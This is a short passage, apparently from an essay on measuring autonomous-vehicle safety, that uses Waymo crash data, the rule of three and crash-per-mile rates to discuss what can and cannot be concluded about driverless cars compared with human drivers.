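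None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but 50 million miles are too few to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.022. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than its human benchmark. That is much stronger evidence about severe crashes, although it comes from the company and doesn't give a separate rate for deaths.

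A crash rate also reflects what an agreement rate leaves out, such as missed pedestrians, late braking, other drivers' reactions and trouble the car gets itself into, and nobody has to decide whether a human driver made the right choice. But it is hard to learn much about individual decisions from a crash rate. In 54 of the 64 Waymo crashes, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor. Measuring the effect of a software change also takes many miles. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a new version would drive about 780,000 miles on average before its first crash of this kind.
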